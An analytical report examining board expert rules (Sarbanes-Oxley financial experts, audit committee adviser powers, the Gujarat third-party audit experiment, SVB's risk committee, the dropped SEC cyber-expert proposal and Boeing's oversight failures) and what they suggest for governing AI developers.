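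The expert rule took effect alongside other reforms. Within a few years, the Act also changed auditing, internal controls, penalties for executives and the auditor's relationship with the board, and the stock exchanges changed their own rules. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that accounting quality seems to have improved after 2002, but that researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the Act, let alone from any one section of it. The exception is the requirement that auditors check internal controls. Companies worth less than $75 million were exempt from it, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below that threshold. They couldn't do the same for the expert rule because it had no such cutoff.

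### Was the evidence good enough to legislate on?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thought that Congress had ignored existing research. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she called the Act emergency legislation that Congress passed during a media frenzy, and argued that its drafters had attached old reform proposals to a scandal those proposals would not have prevented. She criticized four governance mandates, including the requirement that every member of the audit committee be independent.

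Romano collected sixteen studies of independent audit committees. Ten found no benefit from complete independence and one gave inconsistent results. Of the five that did find a benefit, she judged three methodologically unreliable. The few studies of expertise, including Agrawal and Chadha's, were more favorable. Congress had therefore required full independence even though the evidence for expertise was stronger, and had asked companies only to disclose whether their committees had an expert. Even so, Romano did not want to require experts. She pointed out that well-managed companies might be the ones that choose them, in which case forcing other companies to do the same would achieve little. She wanted Congress to make the governance mandates optional.

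Coates and Srinivasan read the research on independence quite differently from Romano. They see a preponderance of evidence that more independent committees are associated with better audits and financial reporting, though they admit that it comes mostly from studies that can't show cause. The two positions are closer than they look, because Romano was asking whether a fully independent committee is better than one with an independent majority. A committee can benefit from more independence without needing to be fully independent.

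Writing nine years after Romano, they reply more broadly that the evidence on the Act's overall value is still inconclusive. Its benefits, such as frauds that never happened, are harder to count than its direct costs. They also dispute that the Act is a set of commands, since much of it works through disclosure. Companies sometimes tolerate an embarrassing disclosure. Of 733 that reported a serious weakness in their internal controls, 30% were still reporting the same one three years later.

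Romano's strongest point is that Congress did not consult the available research on its mandates while writing the Act. But that research mostly concerned independence and the other mandates, so her criticism applies less to the expert rule. She regarded disclosure as the traditional and less costly way to regulate, and the expert rule requires only disclosure. The evidence for the rule was thin in 2002 and is mixed now, which is a reasonable basis for a rule only if it costs little.

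### What this suggests for an AI expert

Anyone adapting the rule for AI would face the same choice between a narrow and a broad definition. The counterpart of an accounting expert is probably someone who has designed or run evaluations of AI models, or closely supervised people who do. A broad definition could also admit former technology executives and investors in AI companies. The share-price and accruals studies support the narrow definition. But Badolato and colleagues' result for former supervisors is a reason not to fill the whole committee with specialists, especially since they found that the whole committee's status mattered, not just the chair's.

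An expert's status may matter as much as the definition of an expert. A respected AI evaluation researcher in her thirties with no other board seats would score badly on Badolato and colleagues' measure of status. She might face a famous chief executive with a large stake in the company, and disclosing her name would not help her much. Bedford and colleagues favor disclosing an expert's experience, status and independence from the chief executive, and the reasons for choosing the committee chair. An AI rule could require the same disclosures at little extra cost.

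Status is not enough either. Enron's Robert Jaedicke had both expertise and prestige, and his committee still accepted Andersen's assurances.

Researchers would also find it much harder to tell whether an AI expert rule worked. Accounting researchers had thousands of companies to compare and could use restatements to identify published figures that had been wrong. Only a few companies build frontier models, and there is no agreed equivalent of a restatement for a safety claim that turns out to be false.

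## The audit committee's power to hire auditors and advisers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also let audit committees hire outside experts, which helps a committee whether or not it has a financial expert among its members. Section 301 of the Act created this power by adding section 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) implemented it through Rule 10A-3.

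Unlike the financial expert rule, Rule 10A-3 is mandatory. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that doesn't comply. If an executive learns of a serious breach, the company must promptly notify the exchange. The exchange then gives the company a chance to fix the problem before delisting it. The rule doesn't cover unlisted companies, however large.

### What the rule requires

Rule 10A-3 first bars audit committee members from accepting consulting or advisory fees from the company, or any other pay except for their work as directors. The ban also covers fees paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm or consultancy in which the member is a partner. Under this rule, Lord Wakeham, the accountant on Enron's audit committee, would have had to give up either his consulting fees or his seat.

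Rule 10A-3 gives the audit committee control of the outside auditor. The committee appoints the auditor, approves the fee and terms, oversees the work, settles disagreements between the auditor and management, and can fire the auditor. The SEC reasoned that an auditor who sees management as its employer has little incentive to raise concerns. At WorldCom, Andersen never told the audit committee that managers had refused it access to the ledger. The rule might have changed that by making the committee the client Andersen had to keep happy.

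The SEC considered giving the committee the same control over internal auditors, who are company employees, but left this out after most commenters opposed it. That was a significant omission, because internal auditors uncovered the WorldCom fraud. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to internal auditors is probably the staff who evaluate the company's own models, and they would still answer to management if the rule were copied exactly.

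The committee must also set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. Employees must be able to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. The SEC pointed out that committees depend on management for information, managers may not report their own questionable practices, and employees may fear reprisals. It let each committee design its own procedures, although some commenters, mainly consultants and other firms that sell such services, wanted detailed requirements. It also refused to limit the procedures to finance staff. But they have to cover only accounting and auditing matters, so an engineer who believed that her company had rigged a safety evaluation would have no right under Rule 10A-3 to tell the directors anonymously.

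The committee's authority to hire advisers comes from the last two requirements. Under the current text in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, the committee may engage "independent counsel and other advisers, as it determines necessary to carry out its duties." The company must provide appropriate funding, "as determined by the audit committee", to pay those advisers and the outside auditor.

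### Why permission is not enough

Suppose an audit committee can hire advisers but doesn't control the money to pay them. It doubts an estimate in the accounts and wants an outside accountant to spend six weeks on it. It has to ask the finance chief, who made the estimate, for the fee. He could refuse, or agree but suggest a cheaper firm that already does work for him. Even if he paid without objecting, he would learn what the committee was worried about, and the accountant would know who had approved the bill.

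The SEC gave similar reasons for the funding requirement. It thought the committee and its advisers could become less willing to confront management if management controlled the money. It asked whether to cap the amount, and nearly all the commenters who addressed the question opposed a cap, arguing that the directors' duties to the company and oversight by the rest of the board would prevent abuse. The SEC agreed. It also made companies cover the committee's ordinary administrative expenses, which the funding clause in the U.S. Code does not mention.

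Who chooses the adviser matters for a similar reason. A firm that management chooses will want management to choose it again, even if the committee pays the bill.

Rule 10A-3 gives advisers no right to see the company's records or interview its staff, so the committee has to use its own authority to get them that access. This could be a serious problem in AI, where a technical adviser might need the unreleased model, a version with reduced safety training, and the raw results of the company's evaluations. If the committee couldn't get any of these, even the best specialist in the field could only give an opinion on the system card.

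The committee also has no duty to hire its own advisers, and Rule 10A-3 does not make the company disclose whether it has. The rule requires disclosure only from companies that rely on certain exemptions. It therefore produces no data on how often committees hire advisers, and investors can't use it to tell a committee that hires specialists every year from one that never has. Enron's directors did not ask for a second opinion on Andersen's warnings, so a right to hire advisers would not have helped unless something had also made them want to use it.

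### Delaware's protection for directors who rely on experts

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert, provided they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. This gives directors a reason to consult experts, because a director who has a careful report from a reputable specialist is much harder to sue than one who relied on her own hunch.

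The selection must be "by or on behalf of the corporation", so management can make it, which is an important difference from section 301. In a lawsuit, an expert the chief executive chose carefully may protect directors just as well as one the committee chose.

The same protection can encourage deference. For example, a board might receive an adviser's report on a new AI model that concludes the safeguards are adequate, but mentions on page 40 that the testers had four days with the model. A director who accepts the conclusion in good faith is probably protected. If she asks whether four days was enough and the adviser says no, she can no longer rely on the report as comfortably. She should still ask, although staying silent may keep her legal position simpler.

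Courts limit how far directors can rely on experts. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Board Duties* warns directors that such reliance is not a safe harbor. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a reliance defense from directors who had approved the sale of their company based largely on a 20-minute oral presentation by its chief executive, without asking how he arrived at the price.

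The defense is also weaker where directors have a personal stake. Uebler's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010) criticized the Delaware Court of Chancery for limiting it to disinterested directors accused of carelessness, and argued that it should cover every director who reasonably relied on an expert in good faith. In *Valeant v. Jerney* (2007), the court reasoned that a broader defense would let hired experts take over the judge's job of deciding whether a self-interested deal was fair. The court's position is stronger, because an interested director has the most to gain from finding an agreeable expert.

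In the 2014 *Rural Metro* case, the Court of Chancery remarked that directors who act unreasonably on expert advice can breach their duties even if they are protected from paying damages. In *Reliance by Directors* (2014), the corporate lawyer Peter Atkins argued that this was unfair to conscientious directors, who care about their reputations as well as their money. But the risk to a director's reputation is one of the few legal pressures to question an expert, so it is worth keeping.

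*Rural Metro* is also a warning about board-hired advisers. The court found that the company's financial adviser had knowingly helped the directors breach their duties in selling the company. The directors had not taken reasonable steps to identify the adviser's conflicts of interest or consider their implications. A board that hires an AI specialist should similarly ask whether the specialist has worked, or hopes to work, for the developer's management.

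The stricter standard in *Rural Metro* applies to sales of control. Courts also scrutinize takeover defenses and interference with shareholder votes more closely than ordinary decisions. A decision to release an AI model would normally be an ordinary business decision, so section 141(e) would probably protect directors about as strongly as it ever does. Delaware law would thus give directors more reason to hire an adviser than to question her advice.

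### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on who should hire and pay a checker comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment conducted with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to both the factory and the regulator.

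The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

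Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put 233 of them into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
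3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their figures matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups. Auditors under the old system had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles in smoke. The colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Readings in that range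 look compliant without looking suspiciously good.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such reports by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Particulate readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have, so some cheating continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at the factories under the new system, so it is unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest auditors. The auditors' qualifications were the same in both groups, but the new system changed whom they had to please and how likely they were to be caught misreporting.

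### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group accounted for part of the average reduction. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

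The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 50% above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits seem to have changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

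The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some weaker evidence that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Even with backchecks, a reputation for leniency remains valuable if factories can still choose their auditors. An auditor can also collect a higher fee and carry on as before if nobody checks the work.

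Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to change its rules. In 2015 it introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the national rules also call for random selection and bar auditors with ties to a project.

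### What a single board could copy

Section 301 goes only part of the way to the Gujarat system. The table compares who controls each part of the check.

| Checker | Who chooses | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The factory | The factory, at a negotiated price | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | A lottery | A central fund, at a set fee | Engineering colleges |
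| Financial auditor under section 301 | The audit committee | The company, on terms the committee approves | The PCAOB |
| Committee's own adviser under section 301 | The audit committee | The company, in an amount the committee sets | Nobody, unless the committee arranges it |

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. They mention the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but not its transfer of the auditor's appointment to the audit committee, so they may underrate the Act. But the committee is part of the company being examined, and the company pays for the work. Directors who would rather not hear bad news can choose a lenient adviser, just as a factory could choose a lenient auditor. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with standing access inside an AI developer, has a related problem if management negotiates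 the terms.

A board would need an outside body to assign its adviser by lottery, but it can copy other parts of the design itself. It can agree in advance on a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and it can find out what a proper evaluation costs and be suspicious of much lower bids. It can also pay a second specialist to repeat a sample of the tests, and tell the first specialist about this beforehand. To limit the cost, the sample could be a fifth of the tests.

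The accuracy bonus would be much harder to copy for AI testing. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a backcheck gives a fairly good estimate of the truth. Two specialists who test the same AI model may honestly disagree because they differ in elicitation, the effort put into drawing out the model's full ability. A bonus for matching the second specialist might reward the first for using the same weak methods. It would be safer to use the second set of results to find disagreements that the directors can ask about.

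Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, and the work was routine enough for any of them to do. Frontier AI has far fewer specialists, and a new one might need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues recognize this problem in financial auditing and suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better there. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but that recent US experience shows this is not enough to keep them honest.

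The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a factory down, whereas a board's adviser reports to directors, who can delay a model's release but may have financial reasons not to. If only the directors see the adviser's report, its effect depends on whether they are willing to delay the release.

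## Expert rules for bank risk and the abandoned one for cybersecurity

In 2010 Congress applied the expert idea again, to banks, as a requirement rather than a disclosure. The Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, required large bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks) to set up a board risk committee with at least one "risk management expert". In March 2022 the SEC proposed a much closer copy of the accounting rule for cybersecurity, but dropped it sixteen months later. Silicon Valley Bank failed between the proposal and its withdrawal, and the investigations that followed show in unusual detail how the bank rule works in practice.

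### What the bank rule requires

Section 165(h) of the Act originally covered listed bank holding companies with $10 billion or more in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises these companies, applies the section through its Regulation YY. A company with at least $50 billion in assets must have a risk committee. A company with $100 billion or more must follow a fuller version of the committee rule, section 252.33, and extra rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash when depositors want it. According to the eCFR, the fuller version applies until the company's assets have been below $100 billion for four consecutive calendar quarters.

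The expert requirement is the same for companies of both sizes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the committee must have at least one member with "experience in identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". Its chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years or be a close relative of a recent executive. The committee must meet at least quarterly, keep records of its decisions and review regular reports from the chief risk officer.

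That phrase about experience is the whole definition. RMA, an association of bank risk managers, contrasted it with the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, which list the attributes of a financial expert (RMA 2020). A former chief risk officer of a big bank clearly qualifies. A retired auditor of big banks or a former big-bank director might also qualify, because the rule doesn't specify how directly involved the person must have been. It also doesn't require the company to name the member publicly. But bank examiners can disagree with the company's choice, whereas judges would usually defer to a board's choice of financial expert.

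### Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). It invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose sharply in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

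On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked for another $100 billion on March 10, the day California's banking regulator closed the bank. In May, the federal deposit insurer estimated its own loss at about $16 billion.

Some version of the risk committee rule covered SVB throughout its rapid growth, and on paper the bank complied. SVB Financial Group's January *Risk Committee Charter* (2022) required members to meet Regulation YY's standards. It also let the committee hire advisers without first asking the board or management, much as an audit committee can. In April the company issued a new *Board Risk Committee Charter* (2022), under which at least one member would have experience managing the risks of large, complex financial organizations.

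The following month, examiners told the board that it had no such person. In a letter dated May 31, 2022, and published the next year, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's regulator wrote that a lack of directors with risk management experience at large financial institutions had hindered the board's oversight. They also found that the risk committee had not held private sessions with the chief risk officer and relied heavily on the chief executive to assess that officer's performance. Under the January charter, the committee itself was responsible for appointing, evaluating and paying the chief risk officer.

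How could the bank promise an expert in April and lack one in May? Part of the answer is how it filled the seats. By default, the January charter gave them to the chairs of the board and its other committees, so directors joined because of the jobs they already had. A week before the bank failed, SVB Financial Group (2023) described its directors in a draft proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders to vote on them. The risk committee then included:

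- a venture capitalist who had run the device maker Palm
- a former chief information officer of the health care group Kaiser Permanente
- a retired Accenture consultant who had once led its banking practice
- a retired senior partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young
- Mary Miller, a former Treasury official who had led the bond division of the investment manager T. Rowe Price.

NACD, a US association of company directors, pointed out in a post that no member of the committee had direct risk management experience. It added that the committee had no chair in 2022, although the rule requires one. The criticism of the members is fair if direct experience means a career in a bank's risk department. But the Fed's wording is loose enough that SVB could have made a reasonable case for Miller, or for the former information chief, who had earlier held management jobs at JPMorgan Chase and Capital One.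 Meanwhile, a director who had spent nine years on the board of Royal Bank of Scotland and a former head of Barclays' investment bank, who joined in September 2022, sat on other committees.

### Would an expert have saved the bank?

An experienced risk manager would have had much to question at SVB. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review reports that the bank had exceeded its own limits for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, management responded to a breach by changing its model's assumptions about deposits, which did not reduce the actual risk. Over the same period, it removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. SVB then repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it had enough cash for a crisis, and management switched to less conservative assumptions in those tests too.

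A director with no technical background could easily have accepted the new modeling assumption as routine. Someone who had run risk management at a large bank would probably have asked why the assumption changed just when the bank was over its limit. This is a good argument for an expert seat, and it would apply equally to an AI developer that changed how it measured a dangerous capability just as a model approached the threshold.

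But one expert might not have been enough, because the other directors could have outvoted an expert who asked the right questions. Management did not properly highlight the liquidity problems in its updates to the board until November 2022. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. The Fed concluded that the board put short-run profits ahead of effective risk management, and one director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

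SVB had also paid for outside expertise. In 2020 consultants compared its practices with the standards for large banks, then helped it carry out a plan to close the gaps. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the same review, the consultants failed to design an effective program. The board, management and the chief risk officer did not realize this until supervisors began finding problems in late 2021. Directors who can't judge risk management themselves may also be unable to judge consultants' advice on it. An expert seat and the authority to hire advisers therefore probably work better together than either does alone.

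### What the examiners did

The examiners noticed the gap in experience and had the access to find out how the committee behaved. Shareholders could not have learned from a proxy statement that the risk committee didn't meet privately with the chief risk officer.

However, supervisors treated the missing experience as a weakness to fix and did not accuse SVB of breaking the expert requirement. They gave the board until August 31 to write a plan that included recruiting criteria and training for directors. They were just as patient when the chief risk officer left in April 2022 and was not replaced until December. The Federal Reserve's reviewers note that supervisors could have cited a violation of section 252.33 but chose not to because SVB was looking for a replacement.

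Federal Reserve supervisors rated SVB's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 and did not downgrade it until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement action, which they had not delivered when the bank failed. Part of the problem was that in 2018 the Fed raised the size threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. Supervisors also took SVB's healthy profits as a sign that its weak risk management was not yet dangerous.

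Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) offered a different diagnosis, comparing the Fed's supervision to management consulting and calling for examiners to focus on the core financial risks that caused SVB to fail. SVB's open supervisory findings support this. The bank had 31 when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. About a dozen concerned technology and data security, and only one, from November 2022, was specifically about interest-rate risk.

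A rule about who sits on a committee encourages examiners to look at the committee, but someone also has to check the risk in the bank's bonds. SVB's examiners were professionals with access to its records, and they mostly underestimated the interest-rate risk too, so it is hard to be confident that one experienced director would have caught it in time.

### Financial experts and risk-taking before 2008

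Research on bank boards raises the possibility that financial experts encourage risk. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US bank holding companies with more financial expertise among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis, by both balance-sheet and market-based measures. Expertise was weakly linked to better performance before the crisis and strongly linked to worse performance during it. Their earlier working paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), found that the link with poor performance during the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

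Similarly, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found that at 200 German regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009, more financial expertise on the supervisory board went with more risk and no better performance. They suspect that the entrepreneurs on those boards were overconfident.

Minton and colleagues think their results are consistent with expert directors supporting the extra risk. That is plausible, but banks that already wanted more risk may also have recruited more financiers. The study also looked at general financial expertise, while the Dodd-Frank rule requires experience in managing risk. It is therefore only indirect evidence against the rule.

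Even so, it suggests a difference between accounting and risk. Shareholders nearly always want accurate accounts, so an accounting expert who serves them usually serves the public too. They don't always want a cautious bank, because they keep the profits from taking risks while the deposit insurer and the wider economy bear part of the losses. An AI developer is in a similar position if it gains from releasing a model early and outsiders would bear most of the harm from a dangerous one. Technical knowledge would help its directors understand that risk, but might not make them less willing to take it.

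### The SEC's cybersecurity proposal

The SEC's cybersecurity proposal would have required only disclosure. It was part of a larger package on how companies report cyberattacks and manage their risk, published in the Federal Register in March 2022. Under a new Item 407(j) of Regulation S-K, a company with a cybersecurity expert anywhere on its board would have had to name that director and fully describe the nature of the expertise. In *SEC outlines new cybersecurity disclosure mandates*, the law firm Davis Polk compared the item to the financial expert rule and called it perhaps the most problematic part of the package.

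Some members of Congress had wanted such a rule since at least 2015, when Senator Jack Reed first introduced a Cybersecurity Disclosure Act. He and others reintroduced versions of it in later sessions, but none passed. The bills would have directed the SEC to make companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise or, if none did, explain how their other cybersecurity measures made up for it.

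The SEC did not define cybersecurity expertise in its proposal. It listed three things for a company to consider, without ruling out others:

1. Work experience in the field, for example as an information security officer, security engineer or security auditor.
2. A degree or certification in cybersecurity.
3. Other knowledge, skills or background in it, such as in assessing security, handling incidents or planning how to keep a business running after an attack.

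A financial expert needs all five attributes, but a cyber expert might have qualified with just one item from the proposed rule's list, even a certificate without any experience. The proposal was also milder than a disclose-or-explain rule, because a company without an expert could have omitted the item, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. Its safe harbor was almost word for word the same as the one for financial experts.

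### Why the SEC dropped it

The SEC adopted the rest of the package on July 26, 2023, by three votes to two, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). Cooley's *SEC adopts comprehensive cybersecurity disclosure requirements* reports that the vote split on party lines. The three Democrats in the majority generally favored new disclosure rules more than the other commissioners did, so even those most likely to support the expert item adopted the package without it.

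Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC declines to require identification of cybersecurity expertise on board* summarizes the objections, several of which resembled those that companies had raised against the financial expert rule twenty years earlier. Some commenters argued that cybersecurity was not "intrinsically different" from other risks that directors assess with or without technical expertise. Others thought that the item would pressure companies to recruit cyber experts, that there were too few candidates, and that boards could become less diverse as a result.

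The SEC accepted that the disclosure might not be material for every company. It was also persuaded that companies design and run effective cybersecurity "largely at the management level", and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee it well (quoted in IR Impact, *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element*, 2023).

The point about materiality is sound, because a payments company and a gravel quarry face very different cyber risks, though both must publish accounts. The argument about management is weaker, because it applies equally to accounting, where Congress had required the SEC to adopt an expert rule. It also assumes that generalist directors can rely on what managers tell them, which WorldCom's directors could not do.

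The shortage of candidates was harder to solve than in 2003, when the SEC could widen its definition of a financial expert. The proposed cybersecurity criteria were already so broad that widening them would have made the label almost meaningless.

According to JD Supra, the final rule requires companies to describe how the board oversees cyber risk, identify any committee responsible and explain how that committee learns about the risks. Companies must also describe management's role, including the relevant expertise of the managers in charge. Investors can therefore learn about a security chief's qualifications, but the rule does not require companies to disclose the same information about the directors who oversee that person.

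### Mandates, disclosures and examiners

The bank rule and the cyber proposal each kept a different part of the financial expert rule.

| | Financial expert | Bank risk expert | Cyber expert (dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have one? | Not under the SEC's rule | Yes | No |
| Definition | Five attributes, all of them necessary | One phrase about experience | None, only factors to consider |
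| Does the company have to publish the name? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who would mainly check? | Investors | Bank examiners | Investors |

The risk expert mandate constrained SVB only to the extent that examiners were willing to enforce it, even though a mandate sounds much stronger than a disclosure rule. The mandate was so vague that the bank could write it into a charter without changing who sat on the committee.

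Disclosure could have helped SVB's investors. The directors were forbidden to publish the examiners' confidential letter of May 2022. In the draft proxy statement of March 2023, the company told shareholders that its nominees had "the requisite skills, experience and other attributes", nine months after examiners had told the board that it lacked depth and experience. If SVB had been required to name its risk expert and describe that person's experience, analysts could have judged it for themselves. They might not have done so while the bank was growing so fast, but examiners would also have had a specific claim to test.

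The cybersecurity proposal had the opposite weakness, because most listed companies, unlike banks, have no examiners who review their security. Nobody would have had both the access and the duty to find out whether a named expert did anything useful. Investors could have learned that a director once ran a security team, but not whether she ever met the company's security chief without the chief executive present. An AI expert rule would have the same weakness wherever no examiner had regular access to the developer.

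## Boeing and the demand for directors who know aviation safety

Aviation has examiners with the kind of access that cybersecurity lacks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of US airliners before they enter service. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed their main claim to go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The settlement that followed requires at least three directors to know something about aviation, engineering or product safety. This is an expert rule for engineering, although it binds only Boeing.

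### The duty of oversight

Directors of a Delaware company can be liable for failing to oversee it as well as for making bad decisions. The state's Court of Chancery described this duty of oversight in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Shareholders can sue if the directors completely failed to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, which means knowingly neglecting their job rather than being careless. The legal protection for directors who rely on experts in good faith doesn't cover such conduct. The judge in *Caremark* thought this was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a case.

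Chief Justice Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders could at least get past the first stage. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019). The court held that directors must at least try to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company's most important risks. Blue Bell's board allegedly had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule that managers report on it. Managers had given the board some good news about safety but withheld worse reports. The court did not accept Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations as a substitute for board monitoring.

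The duty requires directors to make an effort but lets them design the oversight system, so a board with no food scientist could comply. A Delaware court might well treat dangerous capabilities as a central risk for an AI developer, though this is less certain than it was for safety at ice cream or aircraft makers, because those industries already had detailed safety regulation.

### Boeing's board before the crashes

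Zurn had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true at this stage, and the case settled before they could be tested at trial. But the shareholders had more than suspicion to support their claims, because they had obtained over 630,000 pages of Boeing's records before they sued.

Boeing's board had five committees, as Enron's did, and none of them was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on whether Boeing had the money and suppliers to build planes quickly. According to the complaint, the committee never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. Employees' safety concerns went to an internal body that was run by middle managers and had no link to the directors. Many of the directors were political insiders or executives with financial expertise.

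Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011 to compete with a fuel-efficient plane from Airbus. The company would put larger engines on an existing design, which was much faster than developing a new one. Three people who attended the meeting said no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The board left the rest of the project to the chief executive.

The new engines made the plane tend to pitch up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor of a type that often failed, and after a change in 2016, a high reading from that sensor was enough to trigger it. Boeing's own analysis found that a malfunction could be catastrophic if the pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, but the company assumed they would respond within four.

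An aerospace engineer on the board might have asked about the engines in 2011. She would probably never have heard about the sensor or the four-second assumption, because nobody had to report such things to the directors. AI evaluations depend on similar assumptions, such as how much skill and patience an attacker has, and a director with technical expertise can question them only if she knows about them.

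### Between the crashes

Expertise could have made more difference in the four months after the first crash. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA soon estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed it, and Boeing agreed in its own assessment. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about the crash a week after it happened and told them that the fleet was safe.

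On November 12 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the new system from airlines and pilots. Muilenburg told the board that the report was false. The directors first discussed the crash together on November 23, in an optional call without minutes. The agenda for their two-day meeting in December allowed five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February they decided to put off any investigation of their own. The second plane, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on March 10, 2019, and killed 157 people.

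By late November the directors could have read about MCAS in the newspapers. Someone who had worked on aircraft certification would have wanted to know why one faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push a plane's nose down repeatedly. Muilenburg eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash.

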